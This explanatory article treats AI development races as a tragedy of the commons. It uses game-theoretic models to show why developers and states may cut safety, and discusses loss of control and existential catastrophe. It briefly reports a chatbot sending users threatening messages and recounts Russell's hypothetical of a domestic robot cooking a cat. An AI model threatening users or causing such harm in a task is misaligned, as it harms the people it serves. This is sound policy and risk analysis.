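# The tragedy of the commons as a model for AI races and safety underinvestment

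## The tragedy of the commons and how it was applied to AI

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by users who each keep the gain from using it but bear only part of the harm. Economists and ecologists developed the idea to explain overgrazed pastures and depleted fisheries. Several writers on AI have since made a similar argument about the companies and states competing to build advanced AI. Each competitor gains by putting speed ahead of safety while everyone shares the resulting danger, so the field may take more risk than any of its members would choose.

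### The pasture

The English economist William Forster Lloyd described the problem in *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (1833). In the passage reproduced in EncycloSearch's *William Forster Lloyd*, he explains that cattle a man adds to his own field eat food that his other cattle would have eaten, whereas cattle he adds to a common mostly eat food that other people's cattle would have eaten. The ecologist Garrett Hardin named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). A herdsman who adds an animal gets nearly all of its value, or about +1, while all the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing, so he loses only a fraction of 1. He therefore gains by adding the animal, and then another, and every other herdsman reasons the same way.

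Suppose ten herders share a pasture and each considers adding one cow. Each cow is worth 10 to its owner but does 15 worth of damage to the grazing, which costs each herder 1.5.

| Other herders who add a cow | Result for a herder who holds back | Result for a herder who adds a cow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +8.5 |
| 5 | −7.5 | +1 |
| 9 | −13.5 | −5 |

In every row, a herder gains 8.5 more by adding the cow than by holding back. Yet each cow does 15 in damage and yields only 10, so when all ten herders add one, each ends up 5 worse off than at the start. A sole owner of the pasture would bear the full 15 and so would not add the cow, which was Lloyd's point about the private field. The problem arises even with two herders, because each would bear only 7.5 of the damage from adding a cow and still gain 10.

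All ten herders adding a cow is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no herder can gain by changing only their own choice. All ten holding back is not, because any one of them could gain 8.5 by adding a cow. The best-known two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual non-cooperation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the standard version in *Human Compatible* (2019, p. 30). The police question two suspects separately. If both keep silent, each serves two years; if both confess, each serves ten; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves twenty. Confessing shortens a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, so both confess and serve ten years. *Social Impact*, a textbook chapter on artint.info, treats the tragedy of the commons as the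 same game with many players, and the herders' table fits that description.

Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, points out that a tragedy of the commons can also have the structure of other games, such as the stag hunt, where a player does best by cooperating if their partner cooperates too. Herders in a stag hunt need to trust each other, but in a prisoner's dilemma they need something that changes the payoffs, because each would still gain 8.5 by cheating even if they trusted each other completely.

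Hardin later narrowed the claim, writing in Econlib's encyclopedia entry *The Tragedy of the Commons* that an *unmanaged* commons ends in ruin. In his account, the selfish first gain an advantage over the "angels", and then some of the angels notice that they are losing and give up their restraint.

Much of the evidence on managed commons comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose *Governing the Commons* (1990) collected cases of pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that their users had kept going for generations. Ostrom found that users who could talk to one another, monitor one another and punish breaches often avoided the tragedy without selling the resource off or handing it to the state, though she also recorded failures. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade villagers to send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter.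 Russell makes a similar point on page 31, naming quotas, punishments and pricing schemes as solutions that are possible because people can decide to communicate as well as how much to consume. In the herders' case, a fine of 9 per extra cow would be enough, since adding one would then leave its owner 0.5 worse off whatever the others did.

### Why a developer might spend too little on safety

An AI developer can underinvest in safety for two separate reasons, and only one of them needs a rival.

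Suppose a safety test costs a company 10 and prevents 15 of expected harm. If 12 of that harm would fall on outsiders, the company saves itself only 3 by testing, so a company that cares only about profit will skip the test even if it has no competitors. The harm to outsiders is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than whoever causes it. If instead 12 of the harm would fall on the company and 3 on outsiders, a company with no competitors would run the test and come out 2 ahead.

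Suppose that developer now has an equally placed rival, and that a company that tests while the other doesn't loses 5 in market position to the other. Compared with both skipping the test, a company is 3 worse off if it alone tests and 5 better off if it alone skips. Each would gain 2 if both tested, but each does better by skipping whatever the other does, so both skip. Competition created this prisoner's dilemma, because the same company with the same costs was willing to test when it had no rival.

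Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, take up both reasons in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They begin with the ordinary economics of product safety, which gives companies several reasons to make their products safe. Buyers pay less for a product they know is dangerous, a company that sells one loses its reputation, and courts and regulators punish companies when the market doesn't. Askell and her coauthors worry that each of these restraints is weaker for AI.

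Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, just as airline passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software, and neural networks are notoriously hard to explain. Waiting to see what goes wrong is a poor way to find out when a failure might be irreversible. Developers may not know how safe their systems are either, in which case an overconfident company will unintentionally underinvest in safety.

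Liability has different gaps. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to pin on one company. Others could exceed what a company or its insurer could pay, and a company whose losses stop at bankruptcy has reason to give too little weight to the worst outcomes. Many victims will not be customers. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial harms the accused, who did not buy it. Future generations are in an even weaker position because they cannot sue.

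Askell and colleagues saw little regulation aimed at AI in 2019. That observation is now dated, but the difficulties they listed hold up better: regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, companies can move to more lenient countries, and rules that react slowly may come after the damage is done. They add that if progress came in sudden leaps, a company that expected to end up years ahead of everyone else would have little reason to care what customers or courts thought of it.

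All of these factors would affect a developer even if it had no competitors. Competition adds what they call a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its safety effort in response to the others. (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had earlier built a mathematical model of such a race.) When one company cuts its testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut testing too. They end up in roughly the same positions as if nobody had cut, but with more dangerous systems. In the extreme case, the prize is barely worth winning.

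Pharmaceuticals seem to be a counterexample, because being first to market is worth a great deal there too, yet drug companies do not generally race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulators, courts, buyers and industry bodies hold companies in established industries responsible for more of the harm they do, which raises the minimum level of safety to one most people accept. If that is right, competition is dangerous roughly in proportion to how weak the outside restraints are, and the two causes of underinvestment are less independent than they appear in the arithmetic above. They also say that something not yet identified may make such races unattractive in general, and that it might protect AI as well.

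They also treat companies as pure profit-seekers only as a worst case, which they do not find plausible, and a race arises only if coming first brings at least a moderate advantage. Some business research suggests that late entrants often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If that holds for AI, companies have much less reason to trade safety for speed.

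Jon Elster, a social theorist, described a collective action problem as one where each person does better by not cooperating *regardless* of what the others do. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues loosen this definition, so that each person need only do better by not cooperating given what they *expect* the others to do. This includes companies that would gladly be careful if they trusted their rivals to be careful too. So calling the AI race a collective action problem in this sense does not imply that it is a prisoner's dilemma.

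### Companies and states in a race

Russell discusses competition in AI on pages 180–183, starting with a reason for optimism. He imagines a domestic robot left to look after hungry children in a house with an empty refrigerator. The robot cooks the cat, because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. Within hours the story is in headlines everywhere, and the whole domestic-robot industry is out of business. Russell argues on page 180 that because one careless firm could ruin all the others, firms have a strong economic motive to form safety consortia and enforce standards on one another. His example is the Partnership on AI, whose members at the time included nearly all the leading technology companies.

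A page later, Russell is no longer optimistic. The first manufacturer to release a fully autonomous car would gain a huge market advantage, which would grow because more cars on the road collect more data. As a result, he writes, caution and careful engineering seem to count for less in the field than "snazzy demos, talent grabs, and premature rollouts". He concludes on page 182 that life-or-death economic competition is an incentive to cut corners. A scandal would still hurt every firm, but a firm that thinks one unlikely will pay more attention to the market share it could win for itself.

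Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), writing for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, give more weight to that second half in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They argue that developers who follow rigorous safety procedures will be slower and may lose to those who don't, so even companies that want to take care are drawn into the race. Hardin's angels gave in for the same reason. As a sign that the race had begun, they quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said "A race starts today" when the company launched an AI-powered search engine in February 2023. Weeks after the launch, Microsoft's chatbot was sending users threatening messages.

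Their historical evidence is three industrial disasters. Ford, losing sales to imports, set out to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months, and sold it with a gas tank near the rear bumper that could explode in a collision. Boeing, hurrying to compete with Airbus by offering a more fuel-efficient aircraft, introduced a new flight-control system without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes within months of each other killed 346 people. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and injured up to half a million people, after the company had neglected maintenance and staff training as profits fell.

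The Ford and Boeing cases fit the argument more closely than Bhopal, because rivals were the reason both companies hurried. At Bhopal the company was saving money in a declining business, which is competition only in a loose sense. Most of the victims were neighbours rather than customers, so the case illustrates externality at least as well as racing. All three cases were picked because they ended in disaster, so they don't show how often commercial hurry ends harmlessly. The Boeing case is still a reason not to take too much comfort from the drug industry, because competitive pressure affected safety even though aviation is closely regulated.

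Between states, the stakes are higher and there are few outside restraints, since no regulator has authority over them. Russell quotes Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and calls the analysis essentially correct. On this account, national rivalry shifts effort toward making AI systems more capable and away from the problem of keeping control of them. Russell argues that human-level AI is not a zero-sum game, because nobody loses anything by sharing it, but that competing to build it first, before anyone has solved the control problem, is "a negative-sum game" in which the payoff for everyone is minus infinity (p. 183). Read literally, this removes the temptation to defect that defines a prisoner's dilemma, since even the winner of the race gets minus infinity, whereas the herders on the commons were right to expect a benefit from adding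 a cow.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain how a government might knowingly take the risk. Suppose military leaders estimate that giving weapon systems more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of them, with extinction as a possible result, and that refraining means a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They may take the 10 percent. The figures are hypothetical, but even if autonomy removed all danger of defeat, the gamble would make sense only to leaders who thought extinction less than about ten times as bad as losing. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that people fighting wars often do see defeat as the end of everything. The opponent can make the same calculation, so both sides automate, neither gains much, and both live with the added risk. Hendrycks and colleagues consider failure to coordinate and stop AI races the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

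### What the commons would be

It is not obvious what corresponds to the pasture in an AI race. Russell uses the phrase "tragedy of the commons" on page 31, about grazing land and fish stocks, but not in the pages on the AI race. According to the show notes for a later interview, The Trajectory's *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, Russell explores why the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, though the wording is the host's. Askell et al. and Hendrycks et al. both frame their arguments in terms of collective action problems. These writers' arguments have the same structure as Hardin's, in which the gain is private and the loss is shared.

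Economists classify shared goods by whether anyone can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Ocean fish stocks are a common good because it is hard to keep boats off the high seas, and a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. A public good is one that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples, and argue that AI safety is also a public good. A company that pays for safety bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, and others can enjoy the rest without contributing, so companies may invest too little in it.

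Treating safety as a public good rather than a commons barely changes the arithmetic. A herder who holds back a cow loses 10 and produces 15 of benefit that ten people share, much like someone who contributes to a public good and gets back less than they put in. The practical differences are larger. Another herder's cow can eat the grass that one herder spares, whereas every developer can use a published safety technique without depleting it. A single rich sponsor may also be willing to supply a public good. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", whose members gain enough from the good to supply it whatever others do, and suggest that great powers might act this way on AI safety. But they note that some safety work also advances capabilities, so a government may not want to share it.

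The pasture comparison fits better in two cases. One is the AI industry's reputation. In Russell's story of the robot and the cat, every firm draws on that reputation, and a careless firm can use it up. The other is the total risk the world can tolerate, if we think of each hasty release as using some of it.

Even there, the damage may not add up as it does with cows. De Neufville (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the outcome of such problems can depend on one actor or on the combined efforts of many. One extra cow costs each herder 1.5, and nine restrained herders out of ten can save most of a pasture. But nine careful developers would not be enough if a single reckless one could cause the catastrophe alone.

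## Models of developers who trade safety for speed

In a formal model of an AI race, assumptions about what each developer wants, knows and can choose determine what they would all do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built one in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which several later authors have extended or disputed. The paper first appeared as a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

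### The basic race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability c, uniformly distributed between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, which ends the race. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the losers' precautions don't affect the risk.

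The size of µ determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point. If µ is 10, that point is small compared with the usual differences in ability, but if µ is 0.5, it is larger than any difference in ability.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks it is for a rival to succeed. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and when e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe and successful AI is no better than a disaster.

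In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work. All the teams are then in the same position, so we can look for a single safety level that none of them would want to leave.

Imagine that everyone is at such a level and one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win brings it se. The gain from the cut is therefore εse/µ. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. At the Nash equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so se/µ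 = 1/n, which gives

s = µ/(en)

whenever µ is less than en. When µ is larger than that, every team chooses complete safety.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Each team has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI has a 50% chance of working, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams were completely safe, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. Both would prefer that outcome, but they can't sustain it.

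Suppose both teams start at complete safety and one drops to 0.9. That team now wins about 60 percent of the time and expects 0.54, while its rival's expectation falls to 0.41. The best reply to a completely safe rival is about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to 0.70 is about 0.62, and further replies keep falling toward 0.5. This is the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues described in words. It resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that how far a team should cut depends on how far its rival has already cut. A team that went straight to 0.5 against a completely safe rival would expect only 0.44, which is worse than not cutting.

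If enmity (e) is 0.5 instead of 1, the same two teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between groups, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Adding teams strengthens the incentive to cut safety. Each team is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to what would happen if its own AI failed (the ε/n in the derivation), while the benefit of a small cut stays the same.

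### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. In one version each team knows its own capability but not the others', and in another everyone knows everything. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
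| 5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

These figures show what would happen if developers behaved as Armstrong and colleagues assume. They are useful mainly for seeing which changes raise the risk and why. They are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for AI, and e = 1 is the most hostile case the model allows.

Surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for every situation it might be in, and in most of those situations a small cut in safety would not change who wins. With two teams and µ = 2, that is enough reason for both to choose complete safety.

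When each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability. A team with a capability of 2 is still completely safe, but one with 0.4 knows it is probably behind and chooses 0.2. When all capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on the gap between the top two teams. A leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.3, because at that level the other team could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. A close race between two very capable teams can therefore be extremely dangerous, even though either team would have been careful if it had known only its own capability.

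Secrecy about capabilities is often safer than openness. With two teams, enmity e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is about 1 percent if each team knows only its own capability and about 10 percent if everything is public. A reckless team can win under secrecy only if both teams are weak, but under openness the teams only have to be close in capability. When µ is high, adding teams under secrecy can also lower the risk instead of raising it, because a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one. But when enmity and µ are both low, openness can be safer. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 0.5, the risk is 67 percent under openness and 78 percent under secrecy.

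Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify the result further. In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Their model is a contest between two states in which luck also affects who wins. How much a lead improves a state's chance of winning depends on a number m, which they call decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than the other's, it wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1 and about 88 percent when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

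Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the example Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two once decisiveness reaches m = 6. Two evenly matched states that can see each other's capabilities cut safety sharply if a tiny lead settles the race, but they have much less reason to do so if luck may undo the lead. Under private information, the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and a little more luck affects their choices much less. Part of the original finding still holds: a state that doesn't know even its own capability is never more dangerous than one that does.

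Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as it becomes clearer how to build it. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were far more certain that a bomb was feasible, and the work sped up in secret.

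Their example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States, which believed it was behind, built as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The story fits the model's account of a state that thinks it is losing, but it is weak evidence about safety, because the number of missiles a country builds doesn't measure how carefully it builds them.

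In an extension of the model, the loser's carelessness also adds to the danger, as it would if both sides ran risky tests along the way. Both sides then take less care, because part of the benefit of each side's caution goes to the other, as it does when a herder spares the common pasture. When enmity is at its maximum and both sides' precautions count equally, states that don't know their own capabilities choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless the cap of complete safety applies.

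### Firms with limited resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms in a market rather than abstract teams. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do a wide range of cognitive work at human level or above. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe but delays its arrival.

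If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Wioletta Dziuda, an economist at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, said the race gets riskier "as the firms try to outpace one another" (UChicago Harris, 2026). This is an argument against applying the usual preference for many firms to AGI, even though more competition is good for customers in most markets.

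As the risk rises, AGI becomes worth less even to the firm that builds it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm gains 100 if it builds AGI and all goes well, gets nothing if a rival does so, and loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. With few firms in the race, the chance of catastrophe might be 30 percent, and building AGI would be worth 70 − 30 = 40. With many firms, the chance might be 60 percent, and building it would be worth 40 − 60 = −20. But if a rival builds it first, the firm still faces the 60 percent chance of catastrophe with no chance of the prize, so it expects −60. A firm that is sure somebody will build AGI would therefore rather do it itself, even though every firm would be better off if nobody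 did. In a related result from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy.

The same critical size determines whether extra resources make AGI safer. Giving every firm more money or computing power always brings AGI closer. In a market below the critical size, it also lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed, but in a larger market it raises that chance. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors first and then supporting those that remain. That support would still bring AGI sooner, which matters if the world needs the time for something other than the firms' own safety work.

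Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to go slower and take more care, because its competitors then slow down too. The two-team race from earlier shows how this could work, although Armstrong and colleagues did not consider such commitments. Without a commitment, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and each expects a payoff of 0.25. If one team could commit to complete safety, the other's best reply would be 0.82. The careful team would win only a third of the time, but its AI would never cause a disaster, so its expected payoff would rise to 0.33. Its rival's would rise to 0.54, and the risk of disaster would fall from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

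But the promise has to be binding. Once the rival had moved to 0.82, the team that made the promise could raise its own expectation from 0.33 to 0.43 by dropping to 0.70. The rival would foresee this, so it would have no reason to believe a promise the team could take back. UChicago Harris also quotes Bueno de Mesquita's suggestion that AI companies may support regulation for a similar reason, since a rule that binds everyone removes some of the pressure to keep up. That would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for rules while spending billions on building it, but a wish to burden smaller competitors would explain it too.

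### Assumptions that carry the results

All of these races have a single winner, apart from unplanned ties, and that assumption strongly affects whether more competitors mean more danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion a year before the paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In Polborn's model, every player ends up with a working technology unless one of them triggers a catastrophe that destroys them all. The least careful player alone sets the risk, much as de Neufville's point about a single reckless developer suggests. Everyone else then relaxes to that player's level, since being more careful would weaken them without making anyone safer.

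In Polborn's model, two rivals are the worst case if the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, and adding more makes them less reckless. When players are equally strong, the extra chance of winning from a small increase in strength is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players, which gives 0.25 for two players, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. A player who takes more risk than everyone else also endangers itself whether it wins or not. In the race of Armstrong and colleagues, the benefit of a small cut in safety does not shrink as teams join, and a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. Whether these models support having fewer AI companies therefore depends on whether AI is a race with one winner or a contest that leaves several companies in business, although a single developer would be safer than two in either model.

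The models also assume that safety always slows development. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety directly from capability, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues make the two compete for the same resources. Some precautions may make up for the time they take, for example by making a product more reliable. If the first 0.6 of safety in the two-team race did not slow the teams down, both would settle at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The risk would fall from 50 percent to 40 percent, but competition would still keep them from adding the remaining safety, which does slow them down.

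Finally, each developer makes only one decision. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the model of Armstrong and colleagues as a static race, and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as an enriched version of it. A developer in a static race cannot wait to see whether a rival slows down and then do the same, as it could in models where firms respond to each other over time. It also cannot punish a rival for breaking a promise, which was one of the ways Ostrom's villagers protected their pastures.

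## Whether a shared catastrophe makes restraint rational

The main objection to treating the AI race as a tragedy of the commons is that a catastrophe would also strike whoever caused it. A herder who adds a cow to a crowded common still comes out ahead, but a company or country whose AI causes a catastrophe might not. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for someone purely selfish.

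However, sharing the loss is not enough to stop a race. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams suffer from their own disasters and still cut their precautions. Whether restraint is rational depends on how bad and how likely the catastrophe is, and on what each developer expects its rivals to do.

### When cooperating pays

Askell and colleagues describe the choice with four payoffs. A company gets a if it and its rival both develop AI responsibly, b if it alone does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. Let p be its trust, or how likely it thinks the rival is to act responsibly. Cooperating then pays if

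pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Five changes make this easier to satisfy. Askell and colleagues call them high trust (the company trusts its rival more, which raises p), shared upside (it gains more from mutual care, which raises a), low exposure (it loses less from being the only careful one, which raises b), low advantage (it gains less from exploiting a careful rival, which lowers c) and shared downside (it loses more if both are careless, which lowers d). Liability law, for example, lowers c and d.

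The condition is equivalent to p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b). In a prisoner's dilemma, c is larger than a and d is larger than b, so no amount of trust makes cooperating the better choice. In a stag hunt, a is larger than c, and cooperating is the better choice once trust is high enough. Any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would therefore also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true.

### How likely the catastrophe has to be

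*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assigns values to these payoffs. Two sides, such as the United States and China, are deciding whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it first and keeps control, that side gains W and the other loses W. If the first builder loses control, which happens with probability q, both sides get a negative doom payoff, D. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

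Suppose winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −9.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −1.40 |
| 5% | Build | +0.50 | −0.45 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −2.60 |
| 20% | Build | −1.00 | −1.80 |

At a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, a side should pause if its rival pauses and build if its rival builds, which makes the game a stag hunt. The game changes when the expected gain from building alone, (1 − q)W + qD, falls to zero, at q = W/(W + |D|), or 10 percent with these numbers.

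The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued earlier in 2026 that deterrence could not work for AGI unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold is 50 percent only if doom is no worse than winning is good. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, a 1 percent chance of doom is enough for deterrence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10 percent or more. But winning could also be more good than doom is bad, which would raise the threshold. One reader of the post commented that an individual decision-maker might value winning extremely highly, because getting superintelligence soon might mean not dying of old age.

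Passing the threshold makes mutual restraint possible without making it likely. With the post's payoffs, the condition from Askell and colleagues implies that a side should pause only if its trust in the other exceeds (1 − q)W/(q|D|), which is about 44 percent at q = 20 percent and 90 percent at q = 11 percent. A worse defeat raises the trust needed, although the post is right that it cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. If losing cost 5 instead of 1, the trust needed at q = 20 percent would rise from 44 to 71 percent.

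Katzke and Futerman (2025) also describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. They start from two assumptions that people often give as reasons for the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that a state that puts survival first should also worry about losing control of the AI and about the war that a race could provoke.

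### A rival that will race anyway

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, so neither can prevent it by pausing. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from a half to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. The two countries agree on these values.

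A country that accelerates against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the gain is 24. If c is 10, both countries accelerate and each expects 50, although each could have expected 60 at the baseline pace. If c is 30, mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. So the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the advantage of going first outweighs the danger, much as in the LessWrong post.

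But however large c is, a country in this model should accelerate if its rival does, because the rival has already brought the shared cost on both, and holding back would only give up the chance of being first. David Tan builds a more pessimistic argument on this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other side, and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. Each side would lose 500 in a catastrophe. The side that deploys first expects 80 − 100 − 10 = −30, while a side that waits and lets the other deploy expects −100. If each side would lose 5,000 instead, the two figures become −930 and −1,000. Going first is better by 70 in both cases, because both sides lose the same amount in a catastrophe. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide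 region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

A side has more reason to deploy first if it trusts its own safety more than its rival's. If it thinks its rival's AGI would have only a 70 percent chance of being safe, it expects −150 from waiting, and the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 120. Both sides can believe this about each other. Sharing the prize can make restraint rational even when fear of catastrophe does not. If the loser could count on 45 percent of the prize in the original example, waiting would be slightly better than deploying, at −64 against −66.

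The same cancellation appears in the right-hand column of the LessWrong table. At q = 20 percent, building beats pausing by 0.8 if the rival builds, and would still do so even if the payoff from doom were −900. The size of the catastrophe matters only if the rival pauses, because building then creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Tan gives a similar reason for the difference from RAND's result. RAND's countries choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's players are already racing and take the rival's acceleration as given.

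The cancellation also requires that a second racer add no danger. Suppose that either side's AI could escape control, even if it came second, and that the two failures were independent. At q = 20 percent, two racing sides would face a 36 percent chance of doom, and each would expect −3.24. A side that stayed out while its rival raced would expect −2.6, so pausing would be better whatever the rival did. The post's author made the general point in reply to a reader, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their game would change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one.

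In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) deny that countries should treat a rival's racing as inevitable. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of dangers such as nuclear instability and preventive war, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. Rivals might be only slightly behind, or might steal the winning model or sabotage its data centres.

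In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This result is weak because a country facing a racing rival still gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back, so a country with any doubt about its rival would do better to race. They use the numbers only to rank the outcomes, and they add that extinction might be much worse than losing to a rival, which could change the ranking.

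Their argument about influence is more persuasive. A country that races may convince its rival that it has to race too, while one that holds back can still try to restrain the other through agreements, verification or deterrence. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that will race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic. But deterrence could go badly. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot game between the United States and China in which they end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

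### Losses that fall on everyone else

A developer whose own interests favour restraint may still show too little, because it counts only its own loss. In Tan's first example, a side with no rival to fear would deploy once AGI was worth 137.5 to it, while a planner who counted both sides' losses would wait until AGI was worth 262.5.

The gap could be far larger for a whole population. Imagine a selfish executive who values their own life at $10 million and can earn $1 million from a project with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The executive's expected loss is only $100,000, so the project looks worthwhile to them. If eight billion people each value their lives at the same amount, the total expected loss is $800 trillion.

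Some sceptics reply that private and social interests differ little, since the people who build AI bear many of its risks and other people share in its benefits. If the project also made everyone else $1 million better off, society would make the same choice as the executive. Slowing down can also harm many people, since officials who restrict AI may win political credit at home while people around the world wait longer for its benefits.

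This reply hardly applies under the LessWrong post's basic payoffs, because the loser loses whatever the winner gains. If the loser lost nothing, both sides would prefer racing together to pausing together whenever q was below about 5 percent, so they would face no dilemma. They would be in a prisoner's dilemma if q were between 5 and 10 percent, and in a stag hunt if it were above 10 percent.

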